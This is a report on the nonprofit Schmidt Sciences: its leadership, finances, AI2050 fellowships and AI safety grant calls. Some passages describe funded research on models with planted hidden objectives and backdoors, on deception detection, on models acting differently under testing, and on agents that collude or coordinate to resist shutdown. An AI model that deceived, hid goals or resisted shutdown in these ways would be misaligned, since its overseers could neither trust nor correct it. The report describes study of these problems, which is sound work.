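# Schmidt Sciences: its leadership, the AI2050 fellowships and its AI safety research grants

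## Where Schmidt Sciences came from and who runs it

Schmidt Sciences is a nonprofit that funds scientific research. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, and his wife Wendy Schmidt founded it in 2024 and support it with their own money. Its AI arm, the AI and Advanced Computing Institute (the AI Institute), runs the two programs that matter most for AI safety. AI2050, begun in 2022, gives fellowships to researchers working on problems that must be solved for AI to benefit society by 2050. The Science of Trustworthy AI program, which opened in February 2025 as AI Safety Science, gives grants for research on the risks of advanced AI.

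Stuart Feldman, a computer scientist, is the president. Michael Belinsky now appears to head the AI Institute. The last column of the table gives the date of the newest staff page, statement or tax filing that confirms each post.

| Person | Post | Responsibility | Latest confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Founders; directors of the parent fund | Finance the organization; govern its parent | November 2026 as founders; 2024 tax year as directors |
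| Stuart Feldman | President and chief scientist | The whole organization | 23 November 2026 |
| Michael Belinsky | Director, AI & Advanced Computing | Strategy and management of the AI Institute | May 2026 |
| Mark Greaves | Executive director, AI and Advanced Computing | Headed the AI Institute | February 2026; gone from the AI staff list by May |
| James Fox | Senior science associate | Leads the Science of Trustworthy AI program | May 2026 for the post; undated staff page for the duty |
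| Ryan Gajarawala | Associate | Runs AI2050 day to day | May 2026 |

Feldman's position is the clearest. His staff page, Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Feldman*, still listed him as president on 23 November 2026. Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* page, with entries that run to October, includes no announcement of a successor.

It is less clear who holds the top AI post. In February 2026, Schmidt Sciences' *Team* page listed Greaves as executive director of AI and Advanced Computing and Belinsky as "Director". Three months later, the page no longer listed Greaves among the AI staff, and Belinsky's title was "Director, AI & Advanced Computing". The heads of the organization's other centers have titles in the same form (Heidi Cullen is "Director, Climate"), so Belinsky has most likely taken over. But Schmidt Sciences does not seem to have announced a handover, and its *Mark Greaves* page still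 gave his old title, perhaps only because nobody had updated it.

The safety program has also changed leaders. Belinsky led it when Schmidt Sciences launched it in February 2025. A later staff page, Schmidt Sciences' *James Fox*, lists Fox in that role. The page still uses the name AI Safety Science, which suggests that Fox took over within about the program's first year. Gajarawala is the newest of the group and was added to the staff list between February and May 2026. Schmidt Sciences' *Ryan Gajarawala* describes him as in charge of AI2050's "program strategy, execution, and selection".

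### The careers behind the posts

Feldman studied astrophysics and mathematics at Princeton and earned a PhD at MIT, but he is known for his software. In the 1970s he wrote Make at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Make reads a list of which files in a software project depend on which others, then rebuilds only the files affected by a change. Programmers still use it, and it won him the 2003 Software System Award from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing. He also served as the ACM's president. After Bell Labs, he held research and engineering posts at IBM and Google.

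By January 2020 he was chief scientist of Schmidt Futures, the Schmidts' earlier philanthropic initiative, and his job now is largely the same. His current page lists him as responsible for "the Scientific Knowledge programs", a label Feldman (2020) had already used in *Schmidt Futures* for the science side of the older organization.

Greaves holds a Stanford PhD in philosophy and managed programs at DARPA, the US military's research agency, on software agents and on the semantic web, an effort to make web pages machine-readable. He then directed AI work at Vulcan, which managed the assets of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and was a senior AI leader in the national security directorate of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. According to his entry in The Org, an online staff directory, he ran AI2050 at Schmidt Futures before taking over the AI Institute in February 2024.

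Belinsky's background is in philanthropy, not computing. Schmidt Sciences' *Mike Belinsky* lists degrees in economics and government and in public policy, and a job as principal at The Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for foundations and nonprofits. He also co-founded Instiglio, which designs impact bonds, contracts under which investors pay for a social program and are repaid if it meets its targets. If he has replaced Greaves, the AI Institute has gone from a head who managed technical research to one who designs funding, and the technical judgment would have to come from staff below him. In March 2026 the institute was advertising for a senior scientist to provide "technical leadership" under the director (Schmidt Sciences, *Senior Program Scientist, AI and Advanced Computing Institute*, 2026).

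Fox is the only person in the table whose whole research career has been in AI safety. He wrote his Oxford doctorate on it, using game theory, causality and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind was one of his supervisors. Fox was then research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a center that houses safety researchers from several organizations. He works alongside another specialist, Peter Hase, who previously did research at Anthropic, Google and Meta and now divides his time between the institute and Stanford, according to Schmidt Sciences. Gajarawala studied electrical engineering and computer science at Harvard, worked on cloud computing at Microsoft, and built AI tools for measuring carbon emissions and for labeling marine video.

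The May 2026 staff list has only thirteen people under AI and Advanced Computing, including advisers and visiting scientists.

### What moved out of Schmidt Futures

Schmidt Futures was broader than its successor. In January 2020 Feldman described its four areas to a board of the US National Academies: scientific knowledge, technology and society, "shared prosperity", and talent programs that spanned the other three. The science area already had three postdoctoral programs, a program for mid-career researchers, efforts to modernize research at five universities, and more than twenty small grants for risky ideas. It also had six projects using AI to speed up research in fields such as antibiotic discovery, and Schmidt Futures was reviewing 19 proposals for an institute to improve climate models.

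In January 2024 the Schmidts made this science work a separate organization. Their founding statement, published by Schmidt Sciences, calls it a new charity that "evolved from the core science work achieved at Schmidt Futures". The statement doesn't list the transferred programs, and Schmidt Futures' *Our Perspectives* adds only that some programs and grantees are now part of the new organization. Working out the rest requires looking at individual programs.

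AI2050 moved from Schmidt Futures to Schmidt Sciences, which was naming its fellows by March 2024. The AI in Science postdoctoral fellowship and the climate modeling institute also moved. Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Lee*, the page of the scientist who created both, describes his work on them first at Schmidt Futures and then at Schmidt Sciences. The Rhodes Trust's *About Schmidt Science Fellows* still calls that program, a postdoctoral fellowship for researchers changing discipline, an initiative of Schmidt Futures. But Schmidt Sciences has listed the 2024, 2025 and 2026 fellows among its own news, so the Rhodes page is probably out of date.

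Rise, which looks for gifted teenagers around the world and supports them throughout their lives, did not become part of Schmidt Sciences. Rise's *Our Team* presents the two as separate creations of the same founders. The fate of the "shared prosperity" work is unclear. Granted AI, a grant-search site, says that Schmidt Futures dissolved and that all its programs went to Schmidt Sciences. That claim goes further than anything either organization has published and is inconsistent with Rise remaining separate.

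### Legal form and money

Schmidt Sciences is a limited liability company with charitable status. A private foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, owns it, according to Schmidt Sciences' *FAQs*. Its budget is hard to see because the foundation files one tax return covering Schmidt Sciences and everything else it controls.

The fund grew rapidly, according to its returns in ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. Its expenses were $58 million in 2020, $186 million in 2022, $375 million in 2023 and $313 million in 2024. The drop in 2024 is probably due to accounting, since the money actually paid out for charitable purposes rose that year from $255 million to $316 million. The fund received $255 million in contributions in 2024 and ended the year with $1.59 billion in assets.

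How much of the $313 million went through Schmidt Sciences is not public. Granted AI reprints the fund's list of grants for 2024, and among the largest are $10 million for the Obama presidential center and $3 million for a botanical garden in Santa Barbara. Rise cost another $22.8 million, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's think tank on technology and national security, cost $13.4 million. (The site is careless in places. It has Eric Braverman as chief executive, whereas the tax returns show him leaving the fund's board in August 2023. Its list of grants is more useful than its commentary.)

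The founders' and president's letters in Schmidt Sciences' *2025 Impact Report* also give no spending total, and Feldman warns that the report is "not a comprehensive accounting". The organization's announcements provide a rough minimum. Its larger 2025 awards with published amounts total $84 million: $45 million for research on the carbon cycle, $18 million for AI2050 fellows, $11 million for AI in the humanities and $10 million for the new safety program. The list leaves out awards without a published amount, and grantees may receive the money over several years, so the total doesn't show how much the organization spends in a year.

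### Five research areas and the AI Institute's priorities

Schmidt Sciences divides its work among five centers:

- AI and Advanced Computing
- Astrophysics and Space, which is paying for a private space telescope and three observatories on the ground
- Biosciences, where one large program turns farm waste and seaweed into raw material for industry
- Climate
- Science Systems, called Cross-Science Programs at the founding, which supports individual scientists across disciplines

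AI is far from dominant in Schmidt Sciences' funding. Between October 2025 and August 2026, the climate center announced awards of $45 million, $33 million and $26 million, each larger than any AI award with a published amount in the organization's news list.

The AI Institute gave its fullest public account of its aims in its job notices of March 2026, which set out three focus areas. "AI for Science" means using AI to help scientists form hypotheses, run experiments and analyze data, and in this area the institute was also exploring new kinds of computer hardware. "Science of AI" is about understanding and controlling AI systems, both to manage the risks of advanced AI and to make systems more reliable where companies have little commercial reason to do so. It includes AI2050, the Science of Trustworthy AI program, and exploratory work on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside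 a model) and on how AI agents communicate with one another. "Beneficial AI" covers the wider effects of AI on people and has two programs. The Humanities and AI Virtual Institute funds scholars who apply AI to humanities research, and Schmidt Sciences announced a further $10 million for it in October 2026. AI at Work funds research measuring AI's effects on jobs, and awarded just over $3 million in January 2026.

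Safety is thus half of one focus area out of three, at least on paper. It is somewhat more prominent in a notice for resident fellows. Schmidt Sciences (2026) sought up to four recent PhDs who would spend half their time on their own research and half helping the institute, for instance by exploring new grant programs. Two of the five fields it most wanted were trustworthy AI and alignment, and the use of hardware to verify agreements about AI, which could let each party check that the others are complying.

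"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "Misalignment" is when an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In the 2026 call for its safety program, as reproduced in Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, Schmidt Sciences asks why models that have gone through their developers' safety measures still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar conditions, under pressure or over long interactions. Such a call is a "request for proposals", a public document in which a funder states what research it will pay for, how much it offers and the application deadline.

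### Who approves a grant

Schmidt Sciences accepts proposals only in response to its open calls, and otherwise seeks out researchers itself. Its staff screen the proposals. The job notice *Senior Program Scientist* lists assessing expressions of interest and full proposals among the duties, along with managing three to five other scientists and improving the AI team's grantmaking and budgeting. The organization reviews thousands of proposals a year across all its centers and reserves the right to use AI tools to evaluate them, provided the tools keep the contents private. A lead researcher may submit at most two new proposals a year to each call.

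Schmidt Sciences does not say in its FAQs, staff pages or job notices who gives final approval to AI grants, or give an amount above which a grant needs higher approval. The overhead rule in the FAQs applies to any funding the organization "recommends from any source", which hints that it may not always make the final decision itself. An organization that recommends funding usually leaves the formal decision to whoever holds the money, which here would often be the parent fund.

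The Schmidts control that fund. Since Braverman left its board, they have been its only listed directors, both unpaid, and Eric Schmidt is also its president. Feldman is a salaried employee who earned $683,667 in 2024. The founders therefore have the formal power to set the direction of Schmidt Sciences and to refuse a grant, but it is not public whether they use that power on individual grants. Eric Schmidt has been more visibly involved in AI2050, which he launched with the technologist James Manyika as co-chair, but the safety program's launch announcement and staff pages don't mention either founder having a role in choosing its grantees.

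## How the AI2050 fellowships choose and pay researchers

The Schmidts pledged $125 million over five years to AI2050 when they launched it in February 2022. The program chooses individual researchers and supports one project by each. Its "motivating question" is what happened, and which problems people solved, in an imagined 2050 where AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society.

Eric Schmidt and his co-chair, James Manyika, came up with the idea for AI2050. Schmidt Futures traced it partly to *The Age of AI*, which Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Dan Huttenlocher, and partly to an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that Manyika edited. Manyika had been an unpaid adviser to Schmidt Futures since 2019. By the launch he was also Google's new head of technology and society, according to CNBC. He is now a senior vice president there.

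A senior executive of Google, a leading AI developer, co-chairs a program that pays for, among other things, research on auditing AI systems. Schmidt Sciences does not say on AI2050's pages whether the co-chairs vote on who becomes a fellow, or how it handles conflicts of interest. It does say that the work it supports is open-source and published, which limits any advantage Google could gain over its competitors.

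### The Hard Problems list

Fellows must work on at least one of ten "hard problems", which *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* (Manyika, 2023) sorts into four groups. The list doesn't label any of them as safety problems, so the last column below marks those whose examples are largely about AI causing harm or escaping control.

| | Problem, in brief | Group | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overcome the scientific and technical limits of current AI | Capabilities | |
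| 2 | Make AI systems secure, reliable and accurate enough to trust | Capabilities | Yes |
| 3 | Keep increasingly powerful AI under control and aligned with human aims | Capabilities | Yes |
| 4 | Use AI on great challenges such as disease, climate and scientific discovery | Impact | |
| 5 | Handle AI's effects on the economy and work | Impact | |
| 6 | Widen access to AI and participation in its development | Impact | |
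| 7 | Deploy AI responsibly in different settings and cultures | Responsibility | |
| 8 | Manage misuse of AI and competition between countries and companies | Responsibility | Yes |
| 9 | Adapt government, education and other institutions to AI | Co-evolve | |
| 10 | Work out what it means to be human in the age of AI | Co-evolve | |

The problem of control and alignment is closest to what AI safety researchers usually mean by safety. Its examples include goals that developers specify badly or that drift over time, systems that rewrite themselves, and catastrophic risks. The problem of trustworthy systems is much broader and covers bias, toxic output, factual errors and privacy. The problem of misuse and competition, as Manyika describes it, includes both verifiable AI treaties and races in which developers neglect safety.

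The first problem on the list is to make breakthroughs that lead to more powerful AI, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). So a researcher can win a fellowship for making AI more capable as well as for making it safer.

Manyika also defines "solve" broadly enough to include staying well ahead of a problem as AI advances. At the launch, Schmidt Futures promised to update the list often, but the published version dates from June 2023.

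### Nomination and selection

Researchers can't apply. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* describes a closed nomination process for both grades of fellowship but does not name the nominators. Some nominations likely come from the expert group that Schmidt Futures announced at the launch, whose first invitees had helped with the list or written for the *Daedalus* issue. Schmidt Sciences has not confirmed that this group nominates fellows.

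Schmidt Sciences' *Associate, AI2050*, a job notice for the post that Ryan Gajarawala now holds, describes what happens after a nomination. The associate manages selection and review, working with the director of the AI Institute to assess candidates and their proposals, carry out background checks ("diligence") and coordinate a review by experts. The notice also mentions a review committee, but its stated task is to weigh future directions for the program. As with the AI Institute's other grants, it is not public who makes the final choice.

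AI2050 selects Senior Fellows, who are established researchers, for their existing contributions. Early Career Fellows are postdoctoral researchers or professors without tenure, although AI2050 applies this criterion loosely. Dan Hendrycks (2023) and Adam Gleave (2025) won early career fellowships while running AI safety organizations outside universities.

Schmidt Sciences says it generally reserves five senior and 15 early career awards a year, but gives more when the candidate pool is extraordinary. It has named more than 15 early career fellows every year since 2022.

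A closed process saves staff from reading large numbers of weak applications and can reach people who would never have applied, but there is a risk that nominators put forward people they already know. There is some evidence that the fellowships are concentrated at a few institutions. After the 2024 cohort, AI2050 had 71 fellows at 37 institutions (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). A year later it had 99 fellows at 42 institutions, according to The American Bazaar, so 28 new fellows had added only five institutions. Of those 99, 12 are at MIT and nine at Stanford, according to the program's own list, and Moore and Halpern (2026), in *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows*, report five more from the MIT faculty. This does not prove that the nomination process is at fault, since an open competition in AI would probably also favor MIT and Stanford.

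When AI2050 launched, Schmidt Futures promised that fellows would come from Asia, Africa, Europe and Latin America. Asia and Europe are well represented, but of the 99 fellows named through 2025, the program's list has one at an African university and none at a Latin American one.

At least one researcher turned down the fellowship. CNBC reported in 2022 that Rediet Abebe, who studies how AI can help measure and reduce inequality, was among the first fellows named, but she told CNBC that she had declined the award and asked for her name to be removed from consideration. CNBC did not report her reason.

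### What a fellow receives

Early career fellows in the first two cohorts could each receive up to $300,000 over two years, according to Schmidt Futures (2022) and Schmidt Sciences (2024). The totals set aside were slightly too small for every fellow to receive the maximum. Senior awards are much larger. Schmidt Futures allocated up to $7 million to the seven senior fellows of 2023, an average of up to $1 million each.

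Since 2024, Schmidt Sciences has announced one total for both grades. The 2025 total comes from Schmidt Sciences, and the 2026 figures come from *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026).

| Cohort | Senior | Early career | Announced money | Length | Average per fellow per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | Up to $4 million for early career; no figure for senior | 2 years for early career | $133,000 (early career only) |
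| 2023 | 7 | 19 | Up to $7 million for senior; up to $5.5 million for early career | 2 years for early career; not stated for senior | $145,000 (early career only) |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | Up to $12 million | 2 years | $240,000 |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | More than $18 million | 3 years | $214,000 |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | Up to $16 million | 3 years | $190,000 |

The average award rose from $480,000 in 2024 to about $643,000 in 2025, then fell to about $571,000 in 2026. Awards now last three years instead of two, so the average per year has fallen by about a fifth since 2024, even though the total is higher.

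These averages cover both grades, so they don't show what a typical early career fellow receives. If senior fellows still get about $1 million each in total, as they did in 2023, early career fellows would have averaged about $175,000 a year in both 2024 and 2025, and about $150,000 in 2026. In that case, the first drop in the overall average came entirely from spreading the senior awards over a longer period, and only the second affected early career fellows. Schmidt Sciences has not published the split, so this is a guess.

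Fellows also meet once a year to present their findings, and they can get extra money to work on projects together. Separate funding covers unusually large computing needs, which matters to academics who want to train or test large models but have far less hardware than companies do. Schmidt Sciences does not give amounts for either type of funding in its cohort announcements.

### The $125 million pledge

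The announced awards total about $62.5 million, or half of the pledge. That total leaves out the first five senior fellows, for whom Schmidt Futures gave no figure. If they also received about $1 million each, the total is about $67.5 million.

The five years end in early 2027, so the 2026 cohort is probably the last to fall within them. Some of the missing money will have gone on computing, joint projects and the yearly meetings, and the pledge may also cover staff or other research. But these would have to cost nearly as much as the fellowships to account for the gap. By early 2027, fellows will have received less than the total awarded, because the 2025 and 2026 awards will both have much of their three years left to run.

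Schmidt Sciences does not seem to have announced what will follow the pledge, but the length of the latest awards suggests that AI2050 will continue in some form until 2029.

### What the fellows work on

Gleave is chief executive of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and his project is about finding hidden objectives in AI models. One part of the team will build models with sophisticated hidden behaviors, and another will develop tools to detect and remove those behaviors, according to FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025). Since the researchers planted the behaviors, they can check whether the tools found them. The project targets both backdoors inserted by attackers and misalignment that arises by accident. The test is less direct for accidental misalignment, because a tool that finds planted objectives might miss ones that develop on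 their own.

Francis Bach of the French research institute Inria, a senior fellow in the 2026 cohort, also works on auditing, but focuses on what a system does and whether its actions are justified. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, Bach plans an auditing layer that sits outside the AI system. The layer would compare the system's behavior, both in use and in controlled tests, with explicit safety constraints. It would then assess whether the evidence supports an action, or whether the system needs more information or should defer.

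Roger Grosse, a 2024 senior fellow at the University of Toronto, studies failures too rare to show up in testing. A harmful response that occurs once in a million conversations would probably not appear in ten thousand tests, but a service with a hundred million conversations a day would produce about a hundred of them. Grosse is looking for ways to put an upper limit on the probability of such behavior.

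Other fellows use AI for science. Kelly Chibale, a senior fellow at the University of Cape Town, works on fitting drug discovery to the genetic diversity of African populations. Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT economist and computer scientist in the 2026 cohort, wants to turn patterns that AI can detect into theories that scientists can test, since a model may predict an outcome very well without explaining it.

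Other projects study how institutions use AI. Public agencies increasingly rely on it to decide which patients see a doctor or which unemployed workers get job training. Schmidt Sciences' *Juan Carlos Perdomo* describes a 2026 project to develop a theory for making such decisions efficiently and fairly, and to test it with government agencies. The program has also supported an artist, Stephanie Dinkins of Stony Brook University.

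### How much of the 2026 cohort works on safety

AI2050's labels are too broad to show exactly what a fellow works on. Perdomo's page, for instance, lists the hard problem only as "Responsibility", which is the name of a whole group of problems. A fellow listed under "Capabilities" could be working on alignment or on making models more powerful.

Descriptions of 12 of the 28 projects, most of them from announcements by the fellows' own institutions, allow a rough estimate. It counts a project only if the project mainly aims to detect, measure or prevent harmful or uncontrolled behavior by AI systems. It excludes general research on how models learn and work on the fair use of AI by institutions.

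Four of the 12 clearly qualify:

- Bach's auditing layer
- Andrea Bajcsy's methods for steering robots away from unsafe behavior
- Sahar Abdelnabi's defenses against AI agents trusting one another too much
- Maksym Andriushchenko's work on measuring AI capabilities and risks

Daniel Fried's project is a borderline case of safety research. He studies how teams of AI agents can verify one another's commitments in a way that people can follow, which could improve safety or simply help the agents work together better.

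The other seven projects do not qualify. Besides Mullainathan's and Perdomo's, they are Chris Maddison's on drug discovery with scarce data (University of Toronto, *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery*), David Danks's on how AI could reshape human values (UVA School of Data Science, *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship*), Akari Asai's on AI agents for scientific research, Bernhard Schölkopf's on models that learn cause and effect, and Alex Damian's on effective ways to train AI models.

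That puts the share of fellows working on safety at about a third, or about 40% if Fried is counted. The same share of all 28 fellows would be nine to twelve people, who would receive $5 million to $7 million over three years if their awards are average. This estimate is very uncertain because the 12 fellows are not a random sample. If none of the other 16 worked on safety, the share would be only 14%.

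### Results

Schmidt Sciences does not seem to have published an evaluation of AI2050. It evidently wants one, at least for internal use, because the associate's duties include setting up systems to measure the program's "effectiveness and impact".

AI2050 publicly offers only a list of publications and news of fellows' successes. The announcement of the 2024 cohort mentions that Chibale had won the Royal Society Africa Prize, that Daniela Rus had established the company Liquid AI, and that Jacob Steinhardt had co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. These achievements are weak evidence of the fellowship's effect, because AI2050 picks people who are already doing well, and many of them would have gone on to win prizes and start organizations without it. A better test would compare fellows with researchers who were nominated in the same year and narrowly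 missed out, but only Schmidt Sciences knows who those are.

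## How the AI safety program decides what to fund

The Science of Trustworthy AI program selects projects, while AI2050 selects people through closed nominations. Schmidt Sciences publishes a set of research questions, and researchers at universities and nonprofits anywhere in the world can propose ways to answer them.

The program has had three names. It was SAFE-AI ("Safety Assurance through Fundamental Science in Emerging AI") in a draft research agenda of September 2024, then AI Safety Science at its launch, and it had its present name by February 2026. Schmidt Sciences does not seem to have explained why it dropped the word "safety", although its draft agenda, *SAFE-AI* (2024), already warned that "AI safety" is not a well-defined term.

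### The case for the program

The program's main page, Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, starts from the problem that tests of AI systems often fail where people most need them. A model may pass a test and then behave differently on unfamiliar problems, on tasks that run for hours, or when it can use tools such as a web browser. Developers can also train a model to do well on a particular test without making it safer.

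Companies could work on better tests, but Schmidt Sciences thinks they have too little reason to. A better product earns money for the company that built it, whereas basic safety research benefits everyone, including competitors, and may take years to be useful. Academics have more freedom to do this research but less access to the largest models, and most safety research on those models happens inside the companies that make them.

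AI companies do pay for some outside safety research, occasionally alongside Schmidt Sciences, but the amounts are tiny compared with what they spend on building models.

The point about access is harder to dispute. A grant of a few hundred thousand dollars can't pay for training a frontier model, so the program also gives researchers access to other organizations' models and computers. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) reports that the first grantees got computing support from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models. By 2026 Schmidt Sciences was also offering its own computing resources and help from software engineers.

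### Five rounds of funding

The first date in the table is when Schmidt Sciences announced the awards, and the others are when the calls opened. The interpretability date is approximate; Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* listed that call by 25 March 2026.

| Date | Subject | Grant size | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Testing and evaluating language models | $10 million in total, or about $370,000 each | 27 projects |
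| March 2025 | Inference-time compute | Up to $500,000 over 12 to 18 months | 20 projects |
| February 2026 | Misalignment, measurement and oversight | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more, over one to three years | Due summer 2026; none announced |
| March 2026 | Interpretability pilot | $300,000 to $1 million over one to three years | Due summer 2026; none announced |
| June 2026 | Multi-agent safety (joint call) | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million, over one to two years; up to $10 million in total | Due autumn 2026; none announced |

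AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were a large part of the program from the beginning. Twelve of the first 27 project titles mention them, and five of those are about several agents interacting.

The second round was narrower and faster, and focused on inference-time compute, the extra computation a model uses to reason before it answers. By early 2025 the leading AI companies had found that this reasoning made their models much better, and Schmidt Sciences expected it to bring both new kinds of failure and new safeguards. Its call for proposals, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), asked applicants to identify the most critical safety problem or opportunity this change had created and to explain in up to 500 words how they would tackle it. Staff then invited some applicants to write full proposals. Under the call's limits, the 20 projects could have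 cost at most $10 million in total, and they probably cost less.

The February 2026 call offered much more money per project. A single $5 million grant would equal half the funding of the first round. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in the larger proposals, especially ones that would "change what the field believes is possible".

The interpretability pilot covers methods for detecting deception by looking inside a model, and for steering the model away from it. Schmidt Sciences counts a model as deceptive if what it says or does contradicts what it internally represents as true, or as the best action. New methods have to outperform ones that don't use the model's internal workings. This requirement is sensible, since there is little point in looking inside a model if questioning it works just as well. The organization also welcomes negative results that show where ordinary training methods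 work better. If the pilot makes progress, it may lead to a much larger investment.

Schmidt Sciences had earlier planned to run this research as a competition between "red" and "blue" teams, in which the blue teams would have had to find deceptive behavior without knowing in advance what it was. The pilot's call has no such contest, so it will largely be up to grantees to choose tests that are hard enough to be convincing.

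Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation (a charity) and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) joined Schmidt Sciences in the fifth call, with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The call concerns what happens when millions of agents from different organizations interact. Agents that are safe individually may still collude, or pass on errors until a whole network fails. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities: realistic environments for testing groups of agents, the science of how such groups behave, the systems that let agents identify and trust one another, and ways to monitor and control them.

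Schmidt Sciences' full agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, particularly emphasizes the test environments, because results in the other three areas are hard to compare without them. It rules out studies of simple games unless researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents.

Schmidt Sciences does not seem to have announced any winners of the three 2026 calls. In September, its program page still listed only the 47 earlier projects, and in mid-November the news list on its homepage showed no awards from the calls. The program may still be on schedule. Applicants may already have heard privately, and news of earlier awards also came out slowly. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, for example, announced a 2025 award only in April 2026.

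### How reviewers judge a proposal

Schmidt Sciences' staff and outside reviewers assess each proposal as a whole. For the February 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences listed six considerations: fit with the research agenda, scientific rigor, potential impact, feasibility, the team's expertise and value for money. It gave preference to collaborations among several labs. Proposals for the larger grants had to meet a higher standard, and Schmidt Sciences gave priority to projects that were clearly a main focus of the lead researcher.

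The list of common reasons for rejection is more informative than the criteria, most of which any science funder might use. Proposals often fail because they lack a focus, describe methods vaguely, or don't explain what people would learn if the project failed. They also often fail because they propose a new test for AI systems without a credible argument that it is valid. Researchers can produce new AI tests quite easily, so this rule probably excludes many proposals.

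Schmidt Sciences normally pays awards in one-year installments and decides on each new installment after reviewing the team's progress, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A three-year award therefore does not guarantee three years of money. Schmidt Sciences can stop paying for a project that has stalled, but a university may struggle to hire a researcher for three years on one year's funding. The organization will pay for several years in advance where the law or a university's rules require it.

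The organization prefers gifts, which need only a simple letter, to grants with a full contract. Overhead can't exceed 10%, and companies can be partners but can't lead a project. Researchers may use AI to help write their proposals.

### The 2026 research agenda

The first of the agenda's three aims is to understand and forecast misalignment, the pursuit of unintended goals. Schmidt Sciences defines a goal as whatever a system "reliably steers toward across contexts". This definition is based on behavior and leaves open whether the system has anything like an intention.

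One question under this aim is when training leads a model to learn a stand-in for the intended goal, such as winning users' approval instead of helping them. The two goals produce the same behavior as long as users approve only of helpful answers, but not when a user would rather hear something false.

The second aim is to develop better measurements, and interventions that change what a model learns and not just its output. For instance, Schmidt Sciences asks when models behave differently because they are being tested, and how a test can still be informative if they do.

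This aim depends largely on two ideas from the science of measurement. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its results forecast behavior in real use. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a chatbot will admit when it is unsure. A medical exam would lack construct validity because it measures medical knowledge instead. A better test might present cases with crucial facts missing and count how often the chatbot points this out. But real patients describe their symptoms vaguely, and some will push for an answer. The test has predictive validity only if chatbots that do well on it also admit uncertainty to those patients.

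Schmidt Sciences adds a third requirement, that a test should remain informative even when developers are trying to get a high score on it.

The third aim covers groups of interacting agents and the oversight of AI systems that are better than people at the task. Schmidt Sciences wants to know, for example, when a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system and where this fails. In one approach, called debate, two models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope the judge can recognize a flaw that a model points out, even one the judge would never have found alone. Schmidt Sciences says most research on such methods has been theoretical, and it now wants experiments that show when they work and when they fail.

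### How priorities changed after 2024

The 2024 draft was mainly about measurement. Schmidt Sciences asked how to design tests that don't quickly become obsolete, how to tell whether a model's training data included the test questions, and whether results from smaller models apply to frontier ones. The draft doesn't mention the word "misalignment", which is the subject of the first aim in 2026.

Schmidt Sciences has also reversed its position on funding new methods for making AI safer. In 2024 it did not plan to fund methods such as improved fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or machine unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model), though it expected them to become relevant later. In its 2025 call on inference-time compute, it welcomed them. One of the resulting projects, by Atlas Wang's team, is on unlearning. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI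 Grant* describes a plan to remove sensitive information from a model's reasoning as well as its answers. By 2026 such methods made up half of the second aim.

The draft also excluded catastrophic risk, under which it counted AI systems that spread copies of themselves or acquire resources. The multi-agent agenda, by contrast, invites tests of whether groups of agents build up resources and influence, or coordinate to resist shutdown. So the program has moved toward the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most, and away from everyday problems such as hate speech and defamation, which the draft listed as topics for applied research.

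The exclusions may never have been very strict. The first 27 projects included one on benchmarks for agents and cybersecurity, although the draft had excluded research on AI's cybersecurity capabilities. Another was on "Formal Verification of Software". The draft had also excluded conventional formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system has certain properties, but it was about verifying AI models, not software in general, so this project may not have broken the rule.

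Policy research is still out of scope, but the exclusion is worded more narrowly. The draft ruled out all ethics, policy and governance research, whereas the only example of excluded research in the 2026 FAQ is research aimed at advocating a specific policy or law.

### Three funded projects

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, was in the first group of grantees. The program's list of projects gives titles without names, but "LLM-Derived Guardrail for Frontier Models as a Step Towards a Cautious Scientist AI" is almost certainly Bengio's. "Scientist AI" is Bengio's term for a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. A guardrail is a separate system that checks what a model is about to say or do and blocks anything too dangerous. The title suggests that the project would build a first version of the guardrail from an existing large language model (LLM),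 the kind of AI behind chatbots. That should be quicker than designing one from scratch, but the guardrail might share the blind spots of the models it checks.

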